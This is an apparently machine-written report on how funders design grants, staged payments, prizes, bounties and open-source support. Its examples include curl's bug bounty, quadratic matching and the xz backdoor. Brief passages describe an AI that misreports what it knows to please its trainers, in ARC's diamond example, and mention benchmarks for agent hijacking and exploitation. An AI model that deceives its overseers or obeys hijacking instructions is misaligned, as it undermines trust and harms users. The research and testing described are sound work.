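A grant should last long enough for the grantee to have something to show before applying again. An SFF round takes six to eight months, so a group with a one-year SFF grant has to seek the next one after four to six months. Past support doesn't guarantee a renewal, and the evaluators change every round. A three-year grant avoids such early reapplication and can also affect which problems researchers take on, but the funder pays for longer if the work goes badly. One compromise is a two-year grant with a renewal decision after the first year, which gives a group that is turned down a year to find other money.

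SFF also offers matching pledges, which pay out only if the grantee raises money from others. At a rate of three to one, a group has to raise $100,000 to collect a $300,000 pledge. In 2025, almost $10 million of SFF's recommended funding was in matching pledges. MIRI could collect $1,392,000 of its $1,607,000 only by raising money from other donors. Matching pledges can reduce a group's dependence on one funder, but fundraising takes time from research, and some of the other donors would have given anyway.

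### Releasing $160 million in stages

Coefficient's grant to Resolution has a base of $108 million. A further $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on a combination of hiring success and compute needs. The announcement doesn't give exact thresholds for either condition.

Holding money back makes sense for a new organisation, because nobody knows how many good researchers it can hire. Suppose Resolution has a 60 per cent chance of using the whole $160 million well, and a 40 per cent chance of being able to use only the base. If Coefficient paid everything at the start, on average about $21 million would be left idle or badly spent. By waiting, Coefficient can give the rest to someone else if Resolution doesn't need it.

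Both conditions protect Coefficient against giving Resolution more than it can spend, but neither depends on whether the research succeeds. That is probably sensible, because Resolution wants to find out whether rigorous alignment is possible, and evidence that it isn't would also be useful. If the $52 million depended on positive results, researchers would have a reason to choose easy problems or exaggerate their findings.

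A hiring condition can lead an organisation to lower its standards. If the money depended on reaching 60 staff by a certain date, and Resolution had 52 good people a month before, it would be tempted to hire eight more whom it would otherwise have rejected. Instead of setting a headcount target, a funder can reduce this temptation by asking for evidence that strong candidates are accepting offers. The funder should also decide quickly once the grantee qualifies, since an organisation can't promise someone a three-year job with money it may not get.

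The base includes a small budget for Resolution to make grants to other researchers and to shared infrastructure. This brings in specialists whom Coefficient would struggle to hire as grantmakers. But some outside researchers may depend on Resolution for money while disagreeing with its approach.

### Small grants decided in days

BlueDot's Rapid Grants are at the other extreme. They provide up to $20,000, the application takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days. By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,181 grants, averaging just under $3,000. They totalled about $3.5 million, or about 2 per cent of Resolution's grant.

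Small grants don't justify much checking. Suppose an investigation costs $1,000 in staff time and reduces the chance of wasting a grant from 40 per cent to 30 per cent. On a $3,000 grant, it saves $300 on average, so the funder loses money by investigating. On a $160 million grant, the same improvement would save $16 million. A funder that uses the same procedure for both will waste effort on the small grants or take too many risks with the large ones.

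BlueDot takes longer to award larger grants. Career Transition Grants, for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time, average about $59,000 and take 12 days. Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects take about four weeks. Someone who does well with $3,000 can apply for more, and BlueDot then has some evidence of what they can do.

The risk is that nobody checks what hundreds of small grants achieved. BlueDot's public list had 851 entries when it had made 1,181 grants, so outsiders can't yet review them all. BlueDot could ask every grantee for a paragraph after three months and investigate a random 50 in detail, which would take far less work than checking every application.

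### Early signs of trouble

The first sign of delay is usually a missed deadline. Schmidt Sciences promised summer decisions on two calls that closed in May, but still hadn't named its 2026 winners in November. A funder should measure the time from application to receipt of the money, because a quick decision is little help if payment takes months. Lightcone Commons gives its funders two months to pay and bars those who don't. Other signs of delay are applicants taking other jobs or asking to change plans that have gone out of date.

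Dependence on a dominant funder is harder to notice while the funder is still paying. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and many other groups get most of their budget from it. One sign of trouble is that a grantee can't say who would pay its staff if the main funder left. Another is that smaller funders wait for the dominant one to decide first. This may be reasonable, since the SFF critic says that Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient's money, is often happy for others to skip the groups it fully funds and support projects it doesn't. But then no other funder has studied the fully funded groups or is ready to step in if Good Ventures stops paying.

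Pooled evaluators can also become less useful if they copy one another. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 50 per cent chance of missing a good but unusual project. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 3 per cent. If four of them follow the first, it is 50 per cent. Sharing notes helps evaluators catch mistakes, so instead of banning discussion, a fund can have them record their first estimates before reading anyone else's. If the estimates differ widely at first and are almost identical after every meeting, the evaluators may be deferring to the most confident person. Hiring the same people for several funds causes a similar problem. Soares and Mowshowitz, for example, evaluated for SFF in 2025 and for Lightcone Commons in 2026.

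Fast growth can overwhelm a good organisation. BlueDot went from six people to 20 in six months and plans to have around 50 a year later. If each manager can supervise six people, it will need about eight managers instead of three, and most of its staff will have been there for less than a year. Signs of strain include founders who still approve every small purchase, new staff who wait weeks for something to do, and senior researchers who spend most of their time interviewing. A funder that sees these signs can postpone the next payment without reducing the total, which gives the grantee less reason to hide the problem than a cut would.

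## Running a prize, a bounty or a payment for finished work

A funder that makes a grant has to guess who will do good work, while one that offers a prize can wait and see who has done it. But prize entrants have to pay for the work themselves, and most never get their money back.

A prize works best when the funder can check whether an entry meets the goal, nobody knows which approach will succeed, and the people who might find one that does can afford to go unpaid if they fail. If the approach is already known, hiring one contractor is cheaper than having ten teams do the same job. If the funder knows who is likely to succeed, it can give them a grant.

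Much alignment research is too hard to check. *AI safety prizes* argues that nobody can describe a solution to the alignment problem in enough detail to write the rules of a technical prize. One alternative it discusses is a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, awarded only when a varied panel of safety researchers is almost certain that someone has solved alignment. But that would pay nothing for the many smaller improvements likely to come first. Regular prizes for the best papers would reward those improvements, but judging them would take a lot of experts' time.

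Narrower goals can be easier to check. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that philanthropists fund prizes for verification technology, which would help one party confirm what another is doing with AI. If an entrant claims that a monitoring device is tamper-proof, the funder can hire experts to try to tamper with it. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2026) summarises a bill that would have the US National Science Foundation run AI contests with prizes of at least $1 million.

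The funder also has to choose between paying for the best entry by a deadline and paying the first entrant to reach a fixed goal. A deadline allows vaguer rules, but the best entry may not be very good. With a fixed goal, the funder pays nothing until someone reaches it, as with the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prizes for famous unsolved problems. The rules of those prizes leave little to argue about because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof.

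### What ten entrants spend on a $1 million prize

In the standard economic model of a contest for a prize worth V, an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If an entrant spends x and the others together spend X, its expected gain is V × x/(x + X) − x.

- The entrant keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × X/(x + X)² = 1.
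- If there are n equal entrants, then X = (n − 1)x and x + X = nx.
- Putting these into the first equation gives x = V(n − 1)/n².

If ten entrants each spend $90,000 competing for a $1 million prize, each has an expected gain of $10,000, because a one-in-ten chance of winning is worth $100,000. But one entrant will finish $910,000 ahead, and the other nine will lose $90,000 each.

A company or a large university lab can accept those odds because it can absorb the loss and enter other contests. A researcher with $100,000 in savings would have a 90 per cent chance of losing nearly all of it. One who could spend only $20,000 against nine rivals spending $90,000 each would have about a 2.4 per cent chance of winning. The contest therefore favours people with savings or an employer, and these people may not have the best ideas.

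The ten entrants together spend $900,000. In this model, total spending never exceeds the prize, however many people enter, so a prize buys no more work than a grant of the same size. A real contest can draw more work if people enter partly for fun or recognition, or overestimate their chances. But some of the work will be duplicated, and the funder may learn little more from ten teams trying the same approach than from one.

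Stage payments let poorer entrants take part. Suppose the funder asks for short proposals, pays the best four entrants $100,000 each, and keeps $600,000 for the final prize. By the same formula, each finalist spends $112,500, so a finalist who doesn't win loses only $12,500. However, total spending on the work falls to $450,000, and the funder has to choose four finalists before seeing any results, much as a grantmaker would. Stage payments are worthwhile if the people who couldn't otherwise enter have better ideas than those who could.

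The American government used stage payments in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and fix software faults. The White House announced the contest in 2023 with up to $20 million in prizes, according to ITPro's *‘AI Cyber Challenge’ shows US gov is already acting*. The defence research agency DARPA paid seven finalists $2 million each in 2024, a year before the final, and then paid the winner another $4 million.

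Prizes are a poor replacement for ordinary research funding. *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends federal prizes while proposed budget cuts threaten American research. But a laboratory that has just lost its grants can't easily spend $90,000 on a one-in-ten chance of winning.

### Contests for ideas

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, its name for the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In the center's main example, an AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may know the diamond is gone. But if people trained the AI by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may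 say the diamond is still there.

The center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for promising proposals and received 197. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. The center tested proposals by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which the proposal would fail, and published counterexamples for the main groups of entries. It paid about $1,400 per entry and got a list of approaches that don't work and the names of several dozen people who could think seriously about the problem.

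Another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, then granted $72,000 for a research and networking retreat for the winners (Bergal 2023, *April 2023*). A $20,000 prize pays for about five weeks of work at $200,000 a year, so most winners would need more money to turn a proposal into a research project.

A later contest paid much less than its advertised maximum. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for work on corrigibility or goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended, but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. The contest drew 118 entries, and the judges gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000. Holding back the larger prizes was reasonable if no entry deserved one, but someone deciding whether to enter should have planned around the smaller figures.

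The Alignment Research Center has since tried a contest with more measurable results, in which entrants estimate how randomly generated neural networks behave. Besides prizes based on scores, it offers $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves the center's understanding. The center warns in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in finely tuned constants or opaque code that a language model has optimised, which could score well without teaching anyone much. The discretionary prizes give entrants a reason to do more than raise their score, but entrants have to trust the center's judgement.

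### Contests for tests

The 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize was for tasks on which language models did worse as they got larger. Such tasks could reveal harmful behavior that more training would strengthen. In one winning task, hindsight neglect, models were given a description of a bet and its result, then had to say whether taking the bet had been a good decision. Larger models tended to judge the bet by its result instead of its odds.

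The organisers offered $250,000 in prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000. They received more than 80 entries and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, or $55,000 in total, but none of the larger prizes.

Their caution looks sensible now. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google later tested the 11 tasks on models trained with about five times as much compute. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered as the models grew. OpenAI's technical report also showed that GPT-4 did very well on hindsight neglect. The contest had found real weaknesses in the models of 2022, but most of them weren't lasting effects of size. A funder running a similar contest could hold back part of each prize until someone has tested the result on the next generation of models.

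SafeBench, a contest for new safety tests, paid out its whole $250,000 budget, which Schmidt Sciences provided. The Center for AI Safety, which ran the contest, gave three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. One of the second prizes went to CVE-Bench, which measures whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical faults in real web applications. The test runs the agents in an isolated copy of the software so the attacks don't harm anyone.

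SafeBench's first-prize winners included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. Anthropic has reported Cybench scores for its models, and the American government's AI safety institute used AgentDojo in its own research on hijacking. But both came out in 2024, well before the 2025 awards, and might have been built without a contest. SafeBench clearly rewarded useful work, though how much of that work the prize money caused is less clear.

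### The ARC Prize and published code

The ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, is a contest to solve puzzles that are easy for most people but have been hard for AI systems. In the early versions, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Winners have to publish their code. In 2024, a team called MindsAI got the highest score, 55.5 per cent, but didn't publish its code, so the top prize for scores went to a team with 53.5 per cent.

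The organisers lost their best entry because of the rule, but everyone could build on the next best. Without the rule, the sponsors would have been paying for a private advantage. A safety funder should usually copy it, with an exception for entries that would help someone carry out an attack.

In 2025, 1,455 teams entered a harder version, and the best scored 24 per cent. The grand prize required 85 per cent, and nobody has won it in either year. Contest entries run without internet access and on limited hardware, so they can't use a company's largest models.

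The ARC Prize Foundation tests those models separately. Its third set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. A model's score on interactive puzzles can depend on the software that connects it to the puzzles and on how much computing it may use, so contest rules should specify the software and the computing limit as well as the score.

The foundation also has to manage a conflict of interest, because it tests companies' models and five AI laboratories sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. It keeps some puzzles secret so that nobody can train on them, has an academic panel audit the testing, and publishes the ARC Prize testing policy so that outsiders can check the methods. A safety contest with company sponsors would need similar safeguards.

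### A prize for inspecting rival companies

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ISPA ("Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted") Inspection Prize is for starting safety inspections between frontier companies, so it rewards an event instead of a discovery.

杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, describes three roles in each inspection. An independent, non-governmental organisation with experience of auditing AI starts the inspection and takes the main responsibility for it. One company agrees to be inspected, and a rival company supplies experts, compute and AI systems as the organisation's contractor. If two companies inspect each other, each inspection needs its own set of roles.

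Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If others give $10 million, the total reaches $20 million. There is no deadline or formal application, but Manifund says organisations can ask the fund in advance whether their plan would be eligible.

Advance vetting matters because a would-be inspector could spend a year negotiating with two companies and get nothing if either refuses, no matter how hard the inspector works. Even $20 million is small next to the value of a frontier company, so the money is more likely to motivate inspectors than the companies whose consent they need. The companies would need another reason to agree, such as public trust or fear of an accident at a rival.

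It will be easy to check that an inspection took place, but harder to judge its quality. Two companies could agree to a short visit that looks at nothing sensitive. The fund could reduce this risk by paying part of the prize when the inspection starts and the rest after outside experts review what the inspectors could see, how long they had and what the company fixed. It shouldn't pay per fault found, since that would punish a company for good security and give inspectors a reason to exaggerate.

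### Paying for corrigibility research after the fact

The Corrigibility Research Fund planned to spend at least $200,000 in 2026, split roughly equally between grants and prizes, its term for retroactive payments. A researcher can start a project with a grant and may get a prize later if the project turns out well.

The Corrigibility Research Fund doesn't require researchers to apply for its prizes. Its manager, Max Harms, looks for good work on research websites and forums, and anyone can send him suggestions. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he argues that finished work is easier to judge than a proposal, that prizes spare researchers from applying, and that they sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants. The contest model supports his last point only if researchers are working partly for reasons other than the prize, as many in this small field probably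 are.

Harms granted $132,000, about 5 per cent of the roughly $2.5 million that applicants requested, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*. He thought many more of the applicants deserved funding, but there was too little money.

Harms is also the fund's only manager, and this was his first time making grants, as he says in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*. A single judge can decide quickly, but researchers may start writing what they think that judge wants to read. As a precaution, he won't give money to himself, his family or anyone at his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lightcone Infrastructure, which houses the fund, must also approve every payment. In a comment under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, he said he had set aside some prize money for a critic of corrigibility, which should reassure researchers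 who disagree with him.

A prize can help someone who needs money now if an investor funds the work upfront in return for the winnings. Suppose a researcher needs $8,000 for a project that has a 40 per cent chance of winning $25,000. An investor could provide the $8,000 today in return for any prize money. The expected prize is $10,000, so the investor would gain $2,000 on average. The researcher can do the work without risking savings, and the investor has a reason to choose projects carefully. Harms says he would especially like to encourage such partnerships.

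The arrangement works only if the investor believes someone will pay. If the fund has a 50 per cent chance of closing or changing its interests by then, the expected prize falls to $5,000. The investor won't pay $8,000 for it, so the project doesn't happen. A funder with plenty of money and a vague promise may therefore attract less investment than a smaller one that has put its money in a separate account and published its rules.

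The Corrigibility Research Fund paid $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, $8,000 more than planned for September, and hoped to award more than $60,000 in December. If the fund continues into 2027, Harms intends to reward some work from earlier years, and the same work can win more than once, but he warns that the fund isn't guaranteed to last. Lightcone makes every payment as a grant and forbids using the money for private benefit, so an investor should ask beforehand whether a winner may legally pass on a share.

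### curl's bug bounty

A bounty is easier to judge than most prizes because it pays for a small, defined task. The funder can also check a plan before anyone does much work. UK AISI's *Evals bounty*, for instance, invited applications and proposals for tests of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself across the internet.

Software projects have long used bounties to find security faults. One was curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. Stenberg (2018) told curl's developers in *to bounty or not to bounty* that an early attempt had ended that year, when the platform meant to collect the money shut down because too few companies would pay.

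A later bounty, which began in April 2019, went much better. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, credits it with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities (faults an attacker could exploit). It paid a little over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per vulnerability.

Stenberg closed curl's bug bounty at the end of January 2026 because of a flood of bad reports, many written by AI. Seven had arrived within 16 hours, and 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes him as saying that such reports take "a serious mental toll". TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reproduces curl's official notice, which said that a bounty gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems. Even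 Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, thought closing it was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

Cheap reports can ruin a bounty. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and a report takes $200 worth of work. It is worth sending only if it has at least a 20 per cent chance of being right, so maintainers read at most five reports, on average, for each real fault. If AI cuts the cost of a report to $1, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. If each report takes three hours to check, finding a real fault could then take the maintainers 3,000 hours instead of 15, and the senders do almost none of that work.

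### After the money stopped

Stenberg hoped people would keep reporting real vulnerabilities without being paid, and they did, in much larger numbers than he could comfortably handle. By October, most reports were accurate. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting that AI was great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they mattered for security. Several people often ran the same tools and reported the same fault.

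Ending the bounty may have discouraged some of the worst reports, but AI tools also improved over the same months, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Curl no longer needs to offer money to get many reports, so a funder that paid for more would mostly be paying for what curl already gets free.

There are now too few people to assess the reports. Stenberg estimated that each one takes hours or even days to deal with, although the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the fault. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that curl was receiving about ten reports a day during one week in October. At four hours each, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full time.

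Some critics of AI told Stenberg to ignore these reports. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this would leave users exposed to real faults. Some of curl's developers also sell support for it under contracts that require them to keep it secure.

Instead, on 26 October curl began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public, keeping only the serious ones private until it had fixed them. It also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, after a rise in AI-assisted proposals whose senders didn't always seem to understand them.

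At the end of October, curl joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects. The first message, on 5 November, listed 23 ordinary bugs and 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic rated 44 as low severity and one as medium. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that each claimed vulnerability came with a report and a way to reproduce the fault, and many came with a suggested fix. That makes them easier to handle than a bare warning, but someone at curl still has to check all 45.

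A bounty for an open-source project should therefore pay for a tested fix that a maintainer has accepted, and include a fee for the maintainer's time. The project could also ask for a small deposit with each report and return it if the report was made in good faith. This would deter people who send hundreds of guesses, but it could also put off a student or someone in a poor country. Known contributors and first-time reporters might therefore need an exemption.

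### Before announcing a prize

A funder can use the contest formula to choose the size of a prize. If a serious attempt costs $150,000 and the funder wants five teams to make one, the prize needs to be about $940,000. With a prize of $200,000, five teams would spend only $32,000 each, and the funder would probably get five unfinished projects. A small prize can still work when people have already done most of the research for other reasons.

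The funder should also give the draft rules to a few outsiders and ask them to look for ways to win without doing anything useful. Loopholes are much easier to fix before people enter.

| Decision | What to settle before the announcement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The exact result, test conditions and computing budget, and whether the prize has a deadline | A useless entry could win, or a good one could fail on a technicality |
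| Judge | Who decides, their ties to entrants and sponsors, and how an entrant can appeal | Entrants spend more time guessing the judge's taste than studying the problem |
| Size | The cost of a serious attempt, the number of entrants wanted and what happens to unspent money | Few strong teams enter, or the headline amount is far above the likely awards |
| Entry cost | A short first stage, payments to finalists, and a limit on how much judges must read | Only people with rich employers enter, or cheap entries overwhelm the judges |
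| Ownership | Who owns the work, what winners must publish and when they may keep something secret | The best entrants withdraw at the end because their employers won't release the code |
| Follow-on money | A budget and a named contact for winners who want to continue | Winners go back to their old jobs and nobody develops their ideas |

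## Paying for open-source software to be built and maintained

A prize or grant can pay for the first version of a software tool, but someone then has to maintain it for years. Maintainers answer questions, review strangers' code and make repairs whenever other software that the tool relies on changes. Few users notice this work until it stops, whereas the person who launches the tool can publish a paper about it, collect citations and list it on a CV.

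Open-source software takes more work to maintain as it gains users. Suppose one user in 100 asks for help each month, and each request takes half an hour. With 500 users, the maintainer spends two and a half hours a month on requests. With 20,000 users, that rises to 100 hours. A company whose sales had grown fortyfold could hire support staff, but the maintainer still earns the same amount as before, and often earns nothing.

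*How to Not Get Rich* (Overney, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) describes developers who face constant feature requests, support questions and bug reports, and who increasingly report stress and burnout. It cites a survey by GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, in which only 23 per cent of respondents contributed to open source as part of their job. *Studying donations and their expenses in open source projects* cites a 2016 finding that 64 per cent of well-known projects relied on one or two people for most tasks.

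### Billions to rewrite, trillions to use

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company had to rewrite each package it uses. A package that costs $100,000 to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $100,000 to the first figure and $200 million to the second.

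According to The Stack, a technology news site, the researchers based these figures on a census of the packages that companies use and scans of nearly nine million websites. They then estimated from the length of each package how many hours it would take to write. They left out operating systems, so their totals are too low in that respect. The estimated value to users depends heavily on the assumptions. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

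Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that thousands of companies wouldn't each rewrite the same package. One company would write it and sell it to the others. In an appendix, *The Value of Open Source Software* gives an estimate of only $177 million for that case, so Whitacre concludes that companies would spend almost nothing extra if open source didn't exist. He is right that $8.8 trillion is a poor guide to what companies would pay. But $177 million is about 4 per cent of the estimated cost of writing the code once, so it is hard to believe that companies could replace everything for that sum.

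Neither figure shows what a year of upkeep costs, or how much harm would follow if one package lost its maintainer. A more useful finding for funders is that about 5 per cent of developers account for 96 per cent of the value to users, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. A fairly small fund could therefore protect a lot of value if it could find those developers.

### What companies contribute, and why

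Companies support open source mainly with staff time. In GitHub and the Linux Foundation's *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (2024), 159 organisations reported contributions worth $1.7 billion a year. The report estimates from this that all organisations active in open source contribute $7.7 billion a year. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) puts the work of employees and contractors at 86 per cent of the reported value. Of the $162 million in cash that respondents could trace to recipients, 57 per cent went to contractors, 37 per cent to foundations and projects, and only 4 per cent, or about $6.5 million, directly to maintainers.

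The totals are rough. GitHub and the Linux Foundation sent the survey to their own mailing lists, so companies that care about open source were probably more likely to answer, and many didn't know how many hours their staff had contributed. A few large companies also dominate the result. The median organisation contributed about $520,000, while the average was $10.7 million ($1.7 billion across 159 organisations).

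In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole set out the main economic reasons for contributing to open-source software. Programmers can build a reputation, because future employers can read their code. They may also fix faults in software they need themselves. A company may give code away to help sell a product that people use with it. A chip maker, for example, gains when free software makes its chips more useful.

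These motives encourage some kinds of work more than others. A developer who hopes to impress an employer has more reason to build a new feature than to keep answering the same installation question.

Companies also have a selfish reason to contribute their changes instead of keeping them private. In a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations, the average respondent kept 86 private modified copies of open-source components. Each copy took about 60 hours of work whenever a new version came out, or over 5,000 hours for all 86. Wladawsky-Berger reports that respondents put the benefits of contributing at 2.5 times the costs, but this is their own estimate, and the survey's sponsors included an open-source foundation.

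Some of the saving also comes from shifting work to the maintainer, who has to review the company's code, test it and keep it working after the company's engineer has moved on. A company could offset this by paying for the maintainer's review time as well as for the code.

### What sponsorship does to developers

GitHub Sponsors, which started in May 2019, lets people and companies pay developers directly. More than $100 million has gone through it, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. This total is a little over 1 per cent of what companies might contribute in a single year.

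Most developers who ask for sponsors get few or none. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) covers 7,465 developers who had been active for over three months after signing up. Only 37 per cent had received any sponsorship, and 25 had received more than 100 sponsorships. In a survey of those seeking sponsors, about half said sponsorship motivated them a lot, but only 20.7 per cent were satisfied with the income.

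Sponsored developers tend to be busier than others. *GitHub Sponsors* (Shimada, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,697 developers who had sponsors with 5,666 who wanted them but had none. The sponsored developers had typically contributed to 22 fairly popular projects, and the others to nine. But this gap could exist because sponsors chose the busiest people. Followers seem to matter more than activity. In *Who, What, Why and How?*, a developer's number of followers was the best predictor of both getting a first sponsor and getting many.

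*Who, What, Why and How?* examined whether money changes what developers do by comparing the same developers' commits, which are saved batches of code changes, before and after their first sponsorship. Developers made slightly more commits around the date of the sponsorship than before. The increase was so small that a randomly chosen count from after the sponsorship would be higher than one from before it only about 51 times in 100, ignoring ties. The number of commits had been rising slowly before the sponsorship, but it drifted down over the following six months.

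Overney and colleagues found much the same for whole projects. They identified 25,885 projects that asked for donations, mostly through services such as PayPal and Patreon, and followed 337 that had enough activity before and after their first donation. Commits had been rising slowly but began to fall after the first donation. Projects closed reported problems faster just after that donation, but the long-term trend didn't change. Better-funded projects were more active, which again could mean that donors prefer active projects.

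Projects often left much of their money unspent. On Open Collective, a donation service that publishes accounts, 37 per cent of projects receiving over $1,000 a month spent less than a quarter of it, as did 68 per cent of those receiving under $100 a month. Even a well-managed project can't hire anyone with $300 a month, and its volunteers may struggle to agree on which of them should be paid.

Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found larger effects in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. After GitHub Sponsors started, developers who opted in at some point created 54 per cent more new repositories (folders that each hold a project's code) than developers who didn't. Developers can opt in without having a sponsor, so the hope of getting one may have encouraged them to do more.

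But people who planned to do more open-source work also had more reason to sign up. The comparison group could exaggerate the effect too, because Conti and colleagues drew it from people who had been active in early 2018, some of whom may have lost interest in GitHub by 2020. Those who opted in must still have been using GitHub in 2019 or later. The two groups followed similar trends before the programme began, which is reassuring but can't rule out either problem. The paper is also inconsistent about how many people opted in, giving 14,892 on one page and about 10,000 on another.

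After getting their first sponsor, developers created 16 per cent fewer new repositories than those who had opted in to sponsorship but never found a sponsor. They also opened fewer issues, the notes that developers use to report and discuss problems. Their commits didn't change significantly. Conti and colleagues interpret this as crowding out, in which payment weakens a person's other reasons for doing the work.

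A developer who writes as much code as before but starts fewer projects may be spending more time on the ones people already use. This may be what sponsors wanted, since most say they give because they benefit from a developer's existing work. The fall in issues is harder to explain this way, because discussing problems is part of maintenance.

Having sponsors may also make developers feel guilty. One told Shimada and colleagues that they felt bad about ignoring bug reports for too long. Of the 177 sponsored developers who answered the survey, 74 said sponsorship had made no difference, and 65 mentioned motivation. Among those without sponsors, 61 of 129 said they could put only limited effort into their projects.

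Small donations therefore seem to please many developers without leading them to do much more work. The studies provide little evidence about the effect of paying a salary, because so few of the developers received one. A salary could have a much larger effect than $50 a month because it could let a maintainer leave another job.

### Quadratic matching and fake donors

A funder can match small donations with its own money. Under ordinary matching, a project that raises $100 gets another $100 whether the money came from one person or a hundred. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic matching in 2018 to give more weight to the number of donors. Gitcoin, a crypto-based funding platform, has used it to fund open-source projects.

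Under quadratic matching, a project receives in total the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred gifts of $1 yield (100 × √1)² = $10,000, of which the matching fund pays $9,900. A single gift of $100 yields (√100)² = $100, so the fund adds nothing.

The formula is meant to correct for free-riding. Let c be one person's gift and F the project's total.

- If the donor gives one more dollar, the project's total rises by √F/√c dollars.
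- Suppose each extra dollar the project gets is worth v to this donor. The donor keeps giving until v × √F/√c = 1, which means v = √c/√F.
- The square roots of all the gifts add up to √F, so the donors' values of v add up to 1.

The project's funding therefore grows until one more dollar would bring its donors a combined benefit of exactly one dollar. This level of funding maximizes the donors' total benefit minus the project's cost. The result assumes that donors act separately, that each person has one account and that the fund can pay every match in full.

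Real funds usually have too little money to pay the full matches, so they scale them down. Suppose a fund has $5,100 for two projects. Project A has a hundred $1 gifts and qualifies for a $9,900 match. Project B has four $25 gifts and qualifies for a $300 match. The fund can pay half of each match, so A gets $4,950 and B gets $150.

If B's owner splits the same $100 across a hundred fake accounts, B also qualifies for $9,900, and each project gets $2,550. B gains $2,400 without raising any more money from real supporters, and A loses the same amount.

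Identity checks make this harder, but it can still be profitable. If the fund could pay in full and each fake account cost $20 to set up, a project owner would spend $2,100 to create a hundred accounts and give $1 from each, and would collect $10,000. The fraud breaks even at 21 accounts, so the checks would mostly stop small-scale cheating. A fund also needs a cap on what one project can collect, and it can reduce the match for groups of accounts that always support the same projects.

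Even without fraud, this kind of matching helps only projects that people have heard of. Many important packages are several layers below the software people choose to install, so people rely on them without knowing it.

### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils, one such package, compresses files and comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as a hobby, mostly alone.

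In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful code. In 2022, other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained that he was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and that the work was unpaid. Jia Tan gradually gained his trust and permission to publish new versions.

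Two versions of xz released in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux systems.

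A salary for Collin might have helped prevent the attack, because he would have had more time and less reason to accept a stranger's offer. But a paid maintainer who works alone can still trust the wrong person, and Jia Tan did good work for two years before the attack. A funder could have reduced the risk more by also paying a second maintainer with a known identity to check every release. An automatic check that the downloadable release files matched the public code would also have been useful, because part of the attack was only in the release files.

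### Public money, pooled money and company purchases

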